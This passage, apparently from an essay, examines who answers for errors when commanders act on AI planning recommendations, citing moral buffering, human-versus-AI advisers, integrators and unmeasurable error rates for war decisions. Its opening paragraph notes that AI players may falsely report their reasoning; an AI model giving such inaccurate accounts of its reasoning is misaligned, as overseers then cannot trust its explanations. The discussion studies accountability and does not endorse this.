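Reasoning that the model wrote before its answer is better evidence, because it was part of the original run and may have influenced the result. But League and Dawson list falsely reported reasoning among the known problems of AI players, so even this text may not give the real cause. A human witness, such as a crew member interviewed about a shootdown, can also invent reasons afterwards but, unlike the model, may remember something that nobody wrote down.

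### Can a commander answer for a probability?

A commander who approves 1,000 recommendations and expects six to be wrong does not know which six. Some critics conclude that nobody can properly be held responsible for such a decision. We normally blame people only for errors they could have known about and prevented, and it is unclear whether anyone could have done either when the same prompt would usually have produced a different output.

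Dobos and colleagues describe the fear that people will take less care if they can blame the technology when things go wrong. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people escape guilt by sharing the burden of a decision with a machine. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns of a force in which no one fully accepts accountability for an AI's mistakes. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, fear that people will come to see AI as an agent that can bear responsibility, which would let leaders "off the moral hook".

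One reply is that commanders have always acted on uncertain advice, and that nobody can replay an intelligence officer's judgment either. Probasco and colleagues note that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, yet commanders use them. They add that some uncertainty will always remain. For example, thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair, but not how it will land next.

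Human advisers may also be worse than AI tools. In a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools produced courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). A commander who refused such a tool because its errors were unpredictable would have to justify accepting more errors from human advisers.

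The reply rebuts the claim that responsibility requires replay. A commander can answer for the decision to rely on an adviser, judged by what the commander knew or should have found out at the time. But the comparison with human advice leaves out important differences. Unlike an officer, a model cannot answer for its advice. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI system's strategies are, the harder they are for people to understand. Officers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas one model can give the same bad advice to every headquarters that uses it.

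A probability also helps a commander's defence only if somebody has measured it. A court or a parliament can examine the claim "We expected six errors in 1,000 and judged the risk acceptable", but not "The system is usually right". If nobody tested the tool for the task, the main fault may lie with the official who authorised it. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior officers order their staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from that order and not from an individual's automation bias.

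Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that when something fails, people usually blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators, who connect a model to an organisation's data, screens and routines. Their historical example is the Japanese navy's repeated use of one codeword for Midway in 1942, which helped the Americans discover where it planned to attack. In their account, better training in how to use the codes would have prevented this. With a planning tool, integrators may determine whether the reviewer sees the age of a photograph and whether the system keeps a record.

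Müller and colleagues also argue that the comparison with other uncertain tools does not hold for the decision to start a war. If a code fails, the enemy reads the message, and if a recogniser fails, somebody can in principle find out what the object was. But if a model recommends starting a war, nobody can observe what would have happened without the war. Testers could measure how often the model gives that advice but not how often the advice is wrong, so a leader who followed it would have no error rate to cite and would have to defend the war on its merits.
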